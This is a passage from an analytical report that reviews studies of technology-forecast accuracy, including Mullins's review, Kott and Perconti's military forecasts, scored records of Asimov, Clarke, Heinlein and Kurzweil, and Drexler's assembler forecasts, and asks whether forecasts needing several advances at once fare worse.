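The differences between methods were larger. After dropping 12 forecasts with extreme errors, Mullins had these results for the five methods with a reasonable number of cases:

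| Method | Forecasts | Happened at any date | Happened within the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% |

In Mullins's review, experts were worst at foreseeing both whether things would happen and when, contrary to what Fye and colleagues had found. But almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who later devised cross-impact analysis, so the result reflects that study much more than experts in general. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer questionnaires in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Mullins counts 11 successes among its 61 checked forecasts (18%), though she prints the rate as 16.4%. More than a fifth of the expert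 forecasts looked over 35 years ahead, and all of those failed.

A fairer comparison comes from two NASA documents of the 1970s, both about space technology. In the one based on quantitative trends, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded, and in the one based on qualitative trends, 15 of 37 did, for a total of 34 of 65. Assuming these all count as technology forecasts, which seems likely, only 13 of the other 63 technology forecasts in the sample (21%) succeeded.

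Quantitative trend forecasts have a good record, but this may partly be because their subjects were easier to predict, not because each forecast normally covers one measurable thing, as a single-technology forecast does. The documents that used this method dealt with space technology, city populations and farming. Most people who will live in cities in twenty years have already been born, so city populations are easier to forecast than a new machine, whatever method the forecaster uses.

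### Comparison with guessing

Mullins compared these rates with a 21% success rate for random guesses. The figure assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the longest horizon (36 years) plus the largest error left in the data (23 years). For a horizon of *t* years, the window is 1 + 2 × 0.3 × *t* years wide, so the chance that a guess succeeds is

(1 + 0.6*t*) / 59.

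This baseline averages 21% over every horizon from 1 to 36 years. Muehlhauser did not find it, or the similar one in Fye and colleagues' study, convincing. One weakness is that this baseline assumes the event will happen, although more than four in ten of the events in Mullins's sample had not happened.

Mullins found that 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded and 37% of those beyond 20 years, so long horizons did no worse than short ones. But the window for success widens with the horizon. By her formula, a guess succeeds 12% of the time at a ten-year horizon and 31% of the time at horizons spread evenly from 21 to 36 years. The ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as guesses, while the longest ones did only slightly better than guesses. This comparison is much closer than the raw rates to what Fye and colleagues reported about horizons.

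Mullins also writes in her summary that every method beats guessing. The data do not show this for expert opinion, since 17% is below 21%. She tested whether the data ruled out the assumption that each method was at least as good as a guess. With 58 forecasts they did not, but this does not establish that the assumption is true.

Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This doesn't rule out that technologies regularly converged later than forecast, because an error in years can only be measured for events that have happened. A collection of forecasts could include dozens of inventions that were decades overdue and still show no bias. Among the 19 expert forecasts that came true at some date, the event arrived on average six years before the experts had said it would. That average leaves out the other 39 forecasts, which had not come true by the time of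 the study.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti's results are much more favourable. They took 81 statements about ground warfare from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report, an army study and Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020*. Ten senior Army scientists each marked the statements within their expertise, giving 637 marks. Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by favouring the prevailing view and the best-informed experts. The average score was 0.76.

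Kott and Perconti contrast their result with the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons, but much of the difference must come from the scoring rules. For a forecast made in 1996 for 2020, Kott and Perconti count a system that was ready in 2005 as a success, while the 30% rule counts any system that arrived before about 2013 as a failure. Their study also included only statements from authors who had been specific enough. The Army employed both the markers and the two researchers, who present the result as support for using such forecasts to plan research.

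The differences within the study are more informative than the average, since the same people marked everything by the same rule.

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in sight | 0.50 |

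The top three categories, which Kott and Perconti call informational, contain 38 statements with an average score of 0.87. The four physical categories contain 43 statements with an average score of 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 informational statements succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times (P = 0.0044). If a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a failure, the successes drop to 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, and the evidence for a difference is weaker (P = 0.035).

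### Different marks for the same book

The score for *The Year 2000* depends heavily on how strictly a reviewer judges its forecasts. The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, was puzzled by the low result and reassessed the 100 innovations. He found that 49% had clearly occurred by the end of the century and another 25% were close. A generous reviewer could count both groups and report 74%, while a strict one could report 45%.

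Mullins gave the book a score of 12 out of 32, or 37.5%. This is close to Albright's figure, but the two are largely unrelated. The forecasts that Mullins and Muehlhauser single out from the book are about the population, the labour force and installed power capacity in Europe. One of them, a population forecast for 2000, counted as a failure because the checkers found that the event had happened in 1965, two years before the book came out. Five of the 12 forecasts that Mullins dropped for extreme errors predicted things that had apparently already happened when the forecaster wrote. The checkers and the forecasters probably meant different things by the same words, since the forecasters are unlikely to have known so little about their own time.

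Whether so low a score was a mistake depends on how likely Kahn and Wiener thought the innovations were. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with that opinion in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser considered whether "a great likelihood" meant only 65–90%, but rejected that reading. The book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which it describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows probabilities of up to 83%, so the first 100 innovations should each have been above 83%.

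Even Hines's 74% is lower than the success rate Kahn and Wiener expected, so they were overconfident by any of these scores. Nearly all of their overconfidence was about fields other than computers and communication, where about 80% of the innovations arrived, close to what they expected. If they were equally sure of every field, as their wording suggests, they did not notice that some kinds of forecast were much more likely to come true than others.

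### Whether anyone counted the required advances

To test whether convergence forecasts did worse, a study would have to record how many advances each forecast required. Albright recorded the technological field, Kott and Perconti recorded the military function, and Mullins recorded six attributes: the method, horizon, subject, type of publication, where the forecast came from and which region it was about. None of these is even a rough substitute for the number of required advances.

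Fye and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of convergence. They recorded nine attributes, which New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists: method, horizon, technology area, publication type, two geographical attributes, type of prediction, and the technology's maturity and complexity. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy, so the study appears to have found no effect from complexity, the attribute most like convergence.

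That reads too much into the result, because complexity does not necessarily measure how many advances a technology requires. An airliner is complex, but a slightly better one may require no new invention. The sample was also small for this purpose. If complex forecasts succeeded 10 percentage points less often than simple ones, a study of about 300 forecasts, split evenly between the two, would detect the difference only about half the time.

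New Space Economy reports that the Tauri Group extended the collection in 2012, drawing 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verifying 1,055 of them. The group still could not build a model that predicted accuracy from the forecasts' recorded attributes. Mullins could not either in 2018, but she set an extreme standard by requiring a model to account for 80% of the variation in the errors. Forecasts go wrong for so many reasons that one attribute, or even a handful, is unlikely to explain that much. A forecast's dependence on several advances could therefore greatly affect its accuracy and still explain far less than 80% of the variation.

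Muehlhauser notes that the 2012 and 2018 studies both come with spreadsheets listing each forecast and its outcome. Coders who did not know the outcomes could use these for a better test by recording the advances each forecast required, any alternative routes and any common driver. Even with only the 128 technology forecasts from the 2018 study, split into two equal groups, they could reliably detect a gap of about 24 percentage points. Needing five independent advances could easily produce a larger gap, so failing to detect one would at least be evidence against independence.

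### How marking hides dependence

Coders would do better to start from the original documents, because the marking rules remove some of the connections between advances.

Kott and Perconti rewrote forecasts as short, consistent statements. Where an author had written that technology X might be available by 2020 if research on Z made enough progress, they recorded only that X would be available by 2020. This was a reasonable way to get 81 clear statements, but it removed the advance that the author had said was required. It also made cautious forecasts more definite, so an author scored zero when Z failed, even though the prediction had depended on Z. Michael O'Hanlon, whose book supplied more statements than any other source, had discussed the uncertainties at length, and Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they had to ignore that discussion.

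They also knew that a "technology" can mean a component, a complete system that includes it, or an ability the system gives its users. They told their experts to assume the complete system. That is the right choice for a convergence forecast because building a complete system includes integrating its parts, but the experts still had to guess what else each forecaster had in mind.

Mullins's rules have a stronger effect on forecasts with several parts. In an appendix to her report, she instructs coders to split a two-part forecast into two. In her example, a prediction that there will be more error messages and that they will be more helpful becomes one forecast about number and another about helpfulness. If a forecast needs five independent advances, each with an 80% chance of happening, it has a 33% chance of success when marked as a whole. Splitting it into five forecasts raises the expected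 success rate to 80%, and the data no longer reflect that the original forecast needed all five advances.

Splitting has the opposite effect on forecasts that give alternative routes to a result. Another of her examples is a forecast that nanotechnology would grow rapidly if either large companies entered the field or one firm became very successful, and this too is split into two forecasts. If two independent routes can each produce a result, and each has a 50% chance, the result will happen 75% of the time, but the separate forecasts will be right 50% of the time on average. The rule therefore overstates the accuracy of forecasts that need several things to happen and understates the accuracy of those that need only one of several.

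Coders also left out causal forecasts, of the form "because of X, Y will happen", on the ground that nobody can verify them. Only eight of the 769 forecasts were unusable, some because they were causal and others because they were vague. A related rule may have removed more before the count. Under this rule, coders took words such as "may", "could" and "perhaps" to mean a probability of 40–60% and did not treat the statement as a forecast. Someone who understood that an invention depended on four others would have had good reason to write "could", so the rule would have excluded that person's statement and kept one that said "will".

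### Eight forecasts coded as an illustration

Kahn and Wiener's list shows what counting required advances would involve. Muehlhauser names the four innovations that Albright's panel rated best and the four it rated worst, and the table gives a count of required advances for each. The counts are an illustration, not a finding, because they are rough judgments about what was missing in 1967, made with the outcomes already known.

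| Innovation, with its number in the list | Panel's rating | Required advances | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple applications for lasers and masers (1) | Top four | Cheaper, more reliable lasers | 1 |
| Inexpensive high-capacity communication, worldwide and local (71) | Top four | A cheap high-capacity link of any kind | 1 |
| Pervasive business use of computers (74) | Top four | Cheaper computers | 1 |
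| Direct broadcasts from satellites to homes (82) | Top four | Stronger satellite signals; affordable receivers | 2 |
| Human hibernation for hours or days (19) | Bottom four | Inducing it safely; reversing it safely | 2 |
| Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power (27) | Bottom four | Controlling radioactive contamination | 1 |
| Human hibernation for months or years (35) | Bottom four | Inducing it; reversing it; keeping the body healthy meanwhile | 3 |
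| Inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence (79) | Bottom four | Telling warheads from decoys; accurate interceptors; low cost | 3 |

The best-rated innovations required an average of 1.25 advances and the four worst-rated required 2.25, as one would expect if convergence forecasts did worse. But the difference depends on how one scores the two forecasts of human hibernation. One could reasonably treat hibernation as a single unsolved problem and give both forecasts a 1. The average for the four worst-rated then falls to 1.5, and the difference is negligible. The two forecasts also failed for the same reason, so they are closer to one case than to two.

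Nuclear excavation does not fit the pattern. The explosives existed, and the United States had already used one to blast a large crater in 1962. Fallout and public opposition did more to stop the idea than any missing invention. Missile defence fits better, though it is difficult partly because an opponent can keep adding missiles and decoys. A count of technical advances leaves out both politics and an opponent's response.

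All four successes also extended machines that already worked in 1967, whereas nobody had put a person into hibernation. Their wording also let them come true in more than one way. Forecast 71 includes the phrase "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", so any of these routes would do, and the forecast of "multiple applications" for lasers comes true if any few of seven or eight suggested uses work out. Anyone who ignored this wording when counting required advances would have assigned several to each of these two forecasts and mistaken them for successful convergence forecasts.

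These eight are the extremes of the list, so they give no information about the 92 in between, where most of the doubtful cases must be. A real test would also require coders to agree with one another before looking at any outcomes, and the hibernation forecasts suggest that this would be hard.

### The gap between information and physical technologies

The most consistent result in these studies is that forecasts about computing and communication did better than others. Albright's review of a 1967 list, Fye and colleagues' collection, and Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts from the 1990s all found this. If physical technologies usually need more separate advances, the need for those advances to converge might explain the gap.

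Kott and Perconti's full list of statements gives little support to this idea. Many of the informational statements are about combining systems. One is that ground sensors will link up with drones at various altitudes to keep constant watch, and another is that sensors from satellites down to devices on the ground will feed one real-time picture of a whole theatre of war. Several of the physical statements, such as one about a vehicle powered by a hydrogen fuel cell, concern a single main technology. Fye and colleagues' result for robots also fits the idea poorly, because forecasts about robotic and autonomous machines did better than average even though a robot needs sensing, control and machinery to work together.

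Albright attributes the high success rates in computing to a common driver. By 1967 the technologies behind computers and communication had been getting steadily better and cheaper, and forecasters could count on that to continue. A strong enough driver removes most of the disadvantage of needing several advances, so even forecasts with many parts could succeed as often as those in computing did. A driver can also simply make each advance more likely to arrive in time. The published averages don't distinguish the two effects, because both raise the score of the whole field.

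If the common driver keeps convergence forecasts in computing accurate, those that combine many devices should do almost as well as those about one device. The military scores allow a crude check. Statements about sensing, which mostly concern individual devices, averaged 0.95, while statements about command and control, which mostly concern networks, averaged 0.81. Combining devices may therefore make forecasts somewhat less accurate even in computing, but the categories contain only 14 and 16 statements. One of the command and control statements was a prediction that networks would not be able to distribute images on the battlefield. If the experts marked it as false, it alone accounts for more than a third of the difference.

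Some of the gap probably comes from the wording. "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" was a safe prediction in the 1990s. Physical forecasts more often named a level of performance, which gave them more ways to fail. One described a combat vehicle that an aircraft lifts with its crew and carries more than 1,500 kilometres at up to 200 kilometres an hour. The list of weapons against visible targets also contains contradictions, because its authors disagreed. One statement has laser weapons on aircraft and another rules them out, and the statements on electromagnetic guns conflict in the same way. At most seven of the list's nine statements could be entirely true. But this lowers the average for all 43 physical statements by only a few points, so it cannot explain much of a 22-point gap.

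Information technology is also easier to try out. A programmer can change a program and run it again the same afternoon, while the designer of a tank may wait years for the next prototype. Albright describes a similar effect as a loop, in which falling costs make innovation cheaper and let more people contribute and learn, which keeps the trend going. Easier trials would shorten the wait for each advance and would help most with integration, where problems tend to appear only when someone connects the parts. On this account, the number of required advances matters less than how quickly people can find out that one does not work.

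## Scored records of individual futurists

The large reviews pooled forecasts from many people, who differed in skill and boldness as well as in what they forecast. Looking at one person's record removes some of that variation, because the same person made both simple and elaborate predictions. Several people have scored such records since 2012, and their results differ widely, even for the same predictions. The scorers disagree mostly about what counts as one prediction and how much of it has to come true, and both questions matter a great deal for convergence forecasts.

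### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported scores for the mid-twentieth-century science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted reasonably thoughtful people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and who were not famous for having been right. He picked these three because he vaguely remembered them being called the "Big Three" of science fiction.

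The research consultancy Arb did the scoring in about eight weeks. It gathered 475 files covering roughly a third of the writers' non-fiction, excluded their fiction, and searched by computer and by hand for predictions about technology. A prediction scored 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Most predictions had no date, so the scorers usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

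The scorers also rated the difficulty of predictions from 1 to 5, based on how far they seemed to depart from what people believed at the time. A 1 was already generally known, a 2 was the consensus of experts, a 3 was speculative but followed a trend, a 4 went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and a 5 was prescient without being based on a trend. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a 4 or 5.

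| Author | Right | Near miss or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right, leaving out the middle group | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid but hard to judge, and Heinlein unserious. He called their overall record "fine". He had no benchmark, so he read the predictions and asked how obvious they would have seemed. He did not ask for the writers' confidence to be scored, because he thought people could make useful predictions and still be far too sure of them. He argued that if off-the-cuff guesses did this well, the more careful forecasts now being made about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

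Surprisingly, the difficult predictions did almost as well as the rest. Across the three writers, 25 of 62 difficult predictions came true (40%), compared with 146 of the other 327 (45%), and without Heinlein the difficult ones did better. The difficulty ratings are probably too erratic to support much of a conclusion. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke described hormone therapy that holds off death. Arb rated this a 1, as if it were common knowledge, and gave Clarke's flying cars a 2. Even a reliable rating of this kind would measure how unusual an opinion was, and a conventional prediction can still require several inventions.

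### What counts as a hit

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, reviewed a different group of futurists in the same year and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and took those whose predictions were old enough to check. The business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Others had made predictions that were too vague to score, or too few that had come due. Luu then looked at people remembered for good judgment, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 4.5 out of 9, mostly for predictions five to ten years ahead. Luu acknowledged that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison.

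Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly about near misses. Karnofsky left them out of the calculation, whereas Luu considered them misses. Counting them as wrong lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu accepted that these scores were still well above those of the Wikipedia futurists, so near misses explain only a small part of the gap.

Vagueness matters more. Arb itself reported that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none named a year and a measurable level of performance. Luu would have refused to score some that Arb marked right, such as Clarke's or Asimov's statements that something "may well" happen. Arb's scorers sometimes had similar doubts. They gave Clarke full marks for saying that we should start worrying about the values of military robots, but noted that this was "almost too vague to mean anything". Luu is right that a hit rate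 on such statements is weak evidence about the accuracy of precise forecasts. But removing every vague statement would also remove some that the scorers marked wrong, so it isn't clear how far the scores would fall.

The two reviews also chose their futurists in ways that could favour their conclusions. Readers may still remember Asimov and Clarke partly because their predictions have aged well, while Wikipedia's list may over-represent people who became known for extravagant claims. The samples barely overlap, so the difference between 44% and 7% can't be attributed to scoring alone.

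Luu also read the wording of predictions strictly. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. For the same reason, Luu marked wrong the prediction that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. A commenter on an earlier assessment of Kurzweil thought this prediction deserved credit, since neural networks had spread widely and few people in 1999 would have expected it.

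Kurzweil's sentence about neural networks and genetic algorithms makes two separate predictions rather than a convergence forecast, because neural networks can succeed without genetic algorithms. Marking the whole sentence wrong if either prediction fails penalises him for putting them in one sentence. That rule is fairer for something like a display in a contact lens, which is useless without a power supply.

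Arb sometimes made the opposite mistake and gave credit for a whole machine when only part of it existed. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The scorers first marked this right, apparently because planes have autopilots, then changed it to ambiguous after an objection from a reader, who considered it a complete miss. Clarke imagined machines "organizing solid matter in space from the atoms upwards", which is close to Drexler's molecular assembler. Arb labelled this "3D printing" and gave it a 2. Existing 3D printers melt plastic or fuse powder, so the score is for a much easier invention than the one Clarke described.

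### Marking by computer

If an AI model could do the marking, researchers could score many more people and see how much each rule changes the results. In 2025, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tried this on an article Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. In repeated runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17. In the run Spicer reported, the model listed 15 predictions, which matched 10 of Arb's 14, and it gave 7 of those 10 the same mark as Arb did.

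The model's marks were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer had adjusted the instructions a few times to bring them closer, so this agreement is less independent than it looks. Two of the four unmatched predictions were about birth rates, and Spicer suspected that the model had not classed them as technological. The other two were a space station and a return to the Moon, which the model had probably merged with similar predictions about space. Newer models are far more capable than either of these, but someone would still have to specify whether a station and a Moon landing count as one prediction or two.

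### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil had thought harder than most futurists about inventions that depend on other inventions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, with some inventors launching a product "before all of the enabling factors are in place". He tried to work out when those factors would arrive, and for this he relied on what this report calls a common driver. He believed that the price and capacity of every information technology improve exponentially and predictably, so a forecaster can rely on those trends as Moore relied on the trend in chips.

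He applied this in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which made predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. By his own count, 115 of the 147 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", a total of 86%. He called 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) divided the same chapter into 172 predictions and had volunteers check them. Nine people rated as many as they liked on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). A second group worked via Youtopia, a website where altruists earned points for such tasks. The table compares these results with Kurzweil's count and a later assessment of his predictions for 2019.

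| Assessment | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers on 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers on 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers on 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's figure is so much higher partly because of what he counted as correct. He had predicted displays that project images directly onto the eyes, and he counted this as correct because military units had some and a few companies made them. He pointed out that he had never said they would be common. As evidence for his prediction of computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, he cited phones in shirt pockets and music players clipped to sleeves. He also allowed predictions to be a few years late, arguing that they referred to decades rather than exact years.

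These choices raise the scores of convergence forecasts in particular, because a working example in an army laboratory counts as a hit even if making it cheap, comfortable and reliable would take further advances.

Dividing the text differently can change the score just as much. Before he recruited anyone, Armstrong marked ten randomly chosen predictions and found five at least partly true. A reader who marked the same ten accepted two at most. The reader thought this was mainly because Armstrong gave a "weakly true" when most of a prediction held, while the reader wanted every part to be right. The reader added that splitting the predictions into single sentences would have raised the score.

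Commenters on Armstrong's assessment added that linked statements distort the count. If three statements depend on a fourth being true and it turns out false, a volunteer marks four failures where Kurzweil might reasonably count one. A forecaster could also score a thousand successes by predicting computer speed for each of a thousand consecutive minutes.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, he divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 of his 46 volunteers sent back marks. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told the volunteers to judge only whether a statement was true in 2019, however specific or trivial, and to ignore the effects of the pandemic.

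Twenty-four of the volunteers marked every statement. Of the 3,078 marks, 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". Kurzweil's forecasts were much less accurate at 20 years than at 10.

Luu objected that these are shares of marks, not of predictions. If the marks for each statement are averaged, only 3 of the 105 statements come out closest to "true". The correction is fair, but averaging can also mislead. If 27 people call a statement true and 7 call it false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true", although four out of five people thought it had come true. Averaging also hides clear failures, since only 32 statements (30%) averaged 4.5 or more, whereas 52% of marks were "false". Kurzweil's record for 2019 is poor by either method.

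All 34 volunteers would have had to agree for a statement to get a perfect score in either direction, and among those who marked them, they agreed completely on five. All five were failures, and all concerned virtual reality:

- phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes
- projections so good that people cannot tell whether someone is physically present
- a fully convincing artificial sense of touch, widely available
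- the popularity of this technology for medical examinations and sex
- people often preferring to meet this way, even when the other person is nearby

These five failures all describe the same imagined system, which requires displays, sound, touch and communications to work together. If nobody can build it, nobody can prefer it to meeting in person, so the five are closer to one failure and are weaker evidence against convergence forecasts than they look. The two best-rated statements were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a major issue despite strong encryption. Armstrong thought the second was far from obvious in 1999. Neither needed much new technology, so comparing the best and worst statements mostly compares social predictions with technical ones.

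The common driver also fell short of Kurzweil's expectations. He predicted that in 2019 a $4,000 computer (about $6,000 in 2019 money) would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) reports that an Apple iMac Pro costing over $10,000 managed about 11 trillion, or about 1/1,800 of the forecast. Graphics cards offered more calculations for the money, but not enough to close the gap. The forecast covered one measurable quantity in a single technology, and it missed by far more than Moore's did. Kurzweil had assumed that growth would speed up, and a small error in the rate of exponential growth produces a very large error in the result after 20 years.

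Cheaper computing alone would not have made the virtual reality predictions come true, because a convincing sense of touch needs new hardware that touches the skin. In 2020, one commenter on the 2009 assessment thought that Kurzweil had generally overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation, for example, had become useful only in the previous few years. This fits the gap between information and physical technologies in the larger reviews, though it is one reader's impression.

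### One advance or several

Arb published its marks for each prediction, so some of the predictions can be sorted by the advances they required. The first 41 rows of the file on Clarke include 19 technology predictions from his 1986 book about 2019. Three describe no particular device or technique, which leaves 16. The grouping below is a rough judgment made with knowledge of the outcomes.

| Group | Right | Near miss | Wrong |
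|---|---|---|---|
| One main advance (7) | Microphones that tell a voice from a cough; graphic design by amateurs; computers that advise doctors | Films at 60 frames a second | Hormone therapy against death; large-scale fish farming; cars that never need a tune-up |
| Robots (5) | Construction; policing; nuclear inspection; undersea exploration | None | Companions |
| Several advances (4) | None | Beginnings of human-level AI; custom-made bones | Computers that replace many programmers; flying cars |

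The result depends on how many advances the five robot predictions are judged to have needed. If the robots needed only better control, because robots already worked in factories in 1986, then 7 of the 12 predictions that needed one advance came true and none of the 4 that needed several did. A difference at least that large in this direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. If each robot needed new sensing, control and machinery, then 3 of the 7 predictions that needed one advance came true and 4 of the 9 that needed several did, which is almost the same rate. All five robot predictions also come from a single sentence of Clarke's, which the scorers divided by occupation.

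Horizon cannot explain the difference, since Clarke made all 16 predictions in 1986 about 2019. Arb's difficulty ratings cannot explain much of it either, since they average 2.5 for the four predictions in the last row and 2.3 for the other twelve. But the ratings may well miss real differences in difficulty, since they give hormone therapy against death a 1. Some of the marks are doubtful too. By 2019 farms supplied about half of the fish that people ate, so it is hard to see why the fish farming prediction was marked as a failure. The prediction about programmers was wrong for 2019, but AI models began writing large amounts of software only a few years later. Given the waiting-time arithmetic, one would expect a convergence forecast to fail on its date and look much better soon afterwards.

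Coding all 196 of Clarke's long-range technology predictions would be a better test. If they split evenly into two groups, and near misses counted as wrong, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points. But most of the predictions Arb collected have only an estimated date, so the test would be better at showing whether the technologies Clarke predicted arrived at all than whether they arrived on time.

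Kurzweil's list shows a starker but less controlled contrast. He predicted that by 2019 people would experience virtual reality through glasses and contact lenses that beam images onto the retina. In 1999 such a lens required a tiny display, optics that could focus from the surface of the eye, a power supply, a fast wireless link and a way to track the wearer's gaze. Glasses were easier, and by 2019 shops were selling bulky headsets, but nobody was selling the lenses. Kurzweil also predicted that electronic memory would fully replace spinning disks, which required little more than cheaper memory chips. That prediction was also wrong as worded, although the volunteers disagreed about it more than about almost any other statement.

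This comparison rests on eight predictions: the five statements on which the volunteers agreed, and those about the lens, the disks and the $4,000 computer. All eight had a 20-year horizon, and all fell short. Six needed several advances, and the single-technology prediction about disks came closer than those six. Difficulty could easily account for this difference, because a fully convincing artificial world is far more ambitious than a computer without a spinning disk. Kurzweil's record was poorer at 20 years than at 10, but this does not show that the longer horizon was to blame, because he also predicted much bigger changes for 2019 than for 2009.

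Some forecasts that needed several advances came true. Gizmodo's *Robert Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000* reproduces a list from around 1950 that includes a personal telephone small enough for a handbag. That required compact electronics, long-lasting batteries and a network that could pass calls from one transmitter to another. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, as well as to see the person they were calling. Improvements in electronics helped with nearly every advance these two predictions needed. Heinlein also predicted that medicine would conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay, three problems with so little in common that solving one would hardly help with the others. None of them had been solved by 2000. He contradicted himself on the common cold, predicting elsewhere that people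 would probably still be looking for a cure.

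## Nanotechnology forecasts from 1986 to 2002

Forecasts of the molecular assembler depended on more inventions that did not yet exist than almost any other well-known forecasts. During the 1990s, Eric Drexler, who proposed the assembler, and several other scientists predicted dates for it and for inventions expected to follow from it, such as machines that repair living cells.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, traces nanotechnology to a 1959 proposal by the physicist Richard Feynman to build things atom by atom. In a 1981 technical paper, Drexler proposed redesigning proteins to hold reactive molecules in exact positions. Each generation of these molecular machines would help build a better one, until the last could make almost any molecular structure. Drexler presented the plan to a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he called the final machine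 an assembler.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's 1991 description of the assembler as a computer-controlled arm, much like a factory robot. The arm picks up one molecular tool after another. Each tool, like a staple gun with a single staple, carries a few atoms and attaches them to the product through a chemical reaction. Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random, but an assembler would push two molecules together at a chosen spot, using force to supply any energy the reaction needed. Its designers call this mechanosynthesis. Drexler did not think an assembler could build everything that could exist, though critics often assumed he did.

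### What the assembler required

The arm has to be stiff, because heat makes everything at this scale shake. The typical distance by which the tip strays is

√(kT ÷ stiffness),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, a tip held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the tip would nearly always reach the right atom. With a hundredth of the stiffness it would stray by 0.2 nanometres and often miss. Proteins are soft, which is why Drexler's plan needed several generations of machines between the first tools and the assembler.

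Atoms must reach the right spot and bond there in the intended way, without sticking to the tool or rearranging afterwards. Engineers therefore need a set of reactions they can control, and software that predicts how parts made of thousands or millions of atoms will behave, since building each part to find out would be impractical.

Errors are a further problem. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler supposed that an assembler able to copy itself would contain about a billion atoms. If one atom in a million were misplaced, each copy would have about a thousand mistakes. Even with one error in a billion, only 37% of copies would be perfect. The ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, makes a mistake about once every few thousand steps. A good design could tolerate some faults or discard bad parts, but someone would also have to invent a way to do this.

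The last requirement is a way to get from the first tool to a factory. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a single arm placing a million a second would need 1.6 billion years to place them all. The arms therefore have to make more arms. Drexler estimated that a self-copying assembler would take 1,000 seconds to make a copy, so one would become 68 billion in ten hours. On those figures, almost all the delay would come before the first good assembler, and the consequences would follow within days. Drexler and his colleagues later dropped the idea of swarms of tiny replicators. According to Foresight, they settled on a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven, which was more efficient and less alarming. Such a machine would still contain vast numbers of molecular arms.

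### The dates Drexler gave

*Engines of Creation* argued mainly about what was possible, though people often credit it with a forecast of assemblers within 30 years. In Foresight's summary, Drexler was confident that important technologies would advance to the limits set by physical law, but thought nobody could confidently predict how, when or at what cost.

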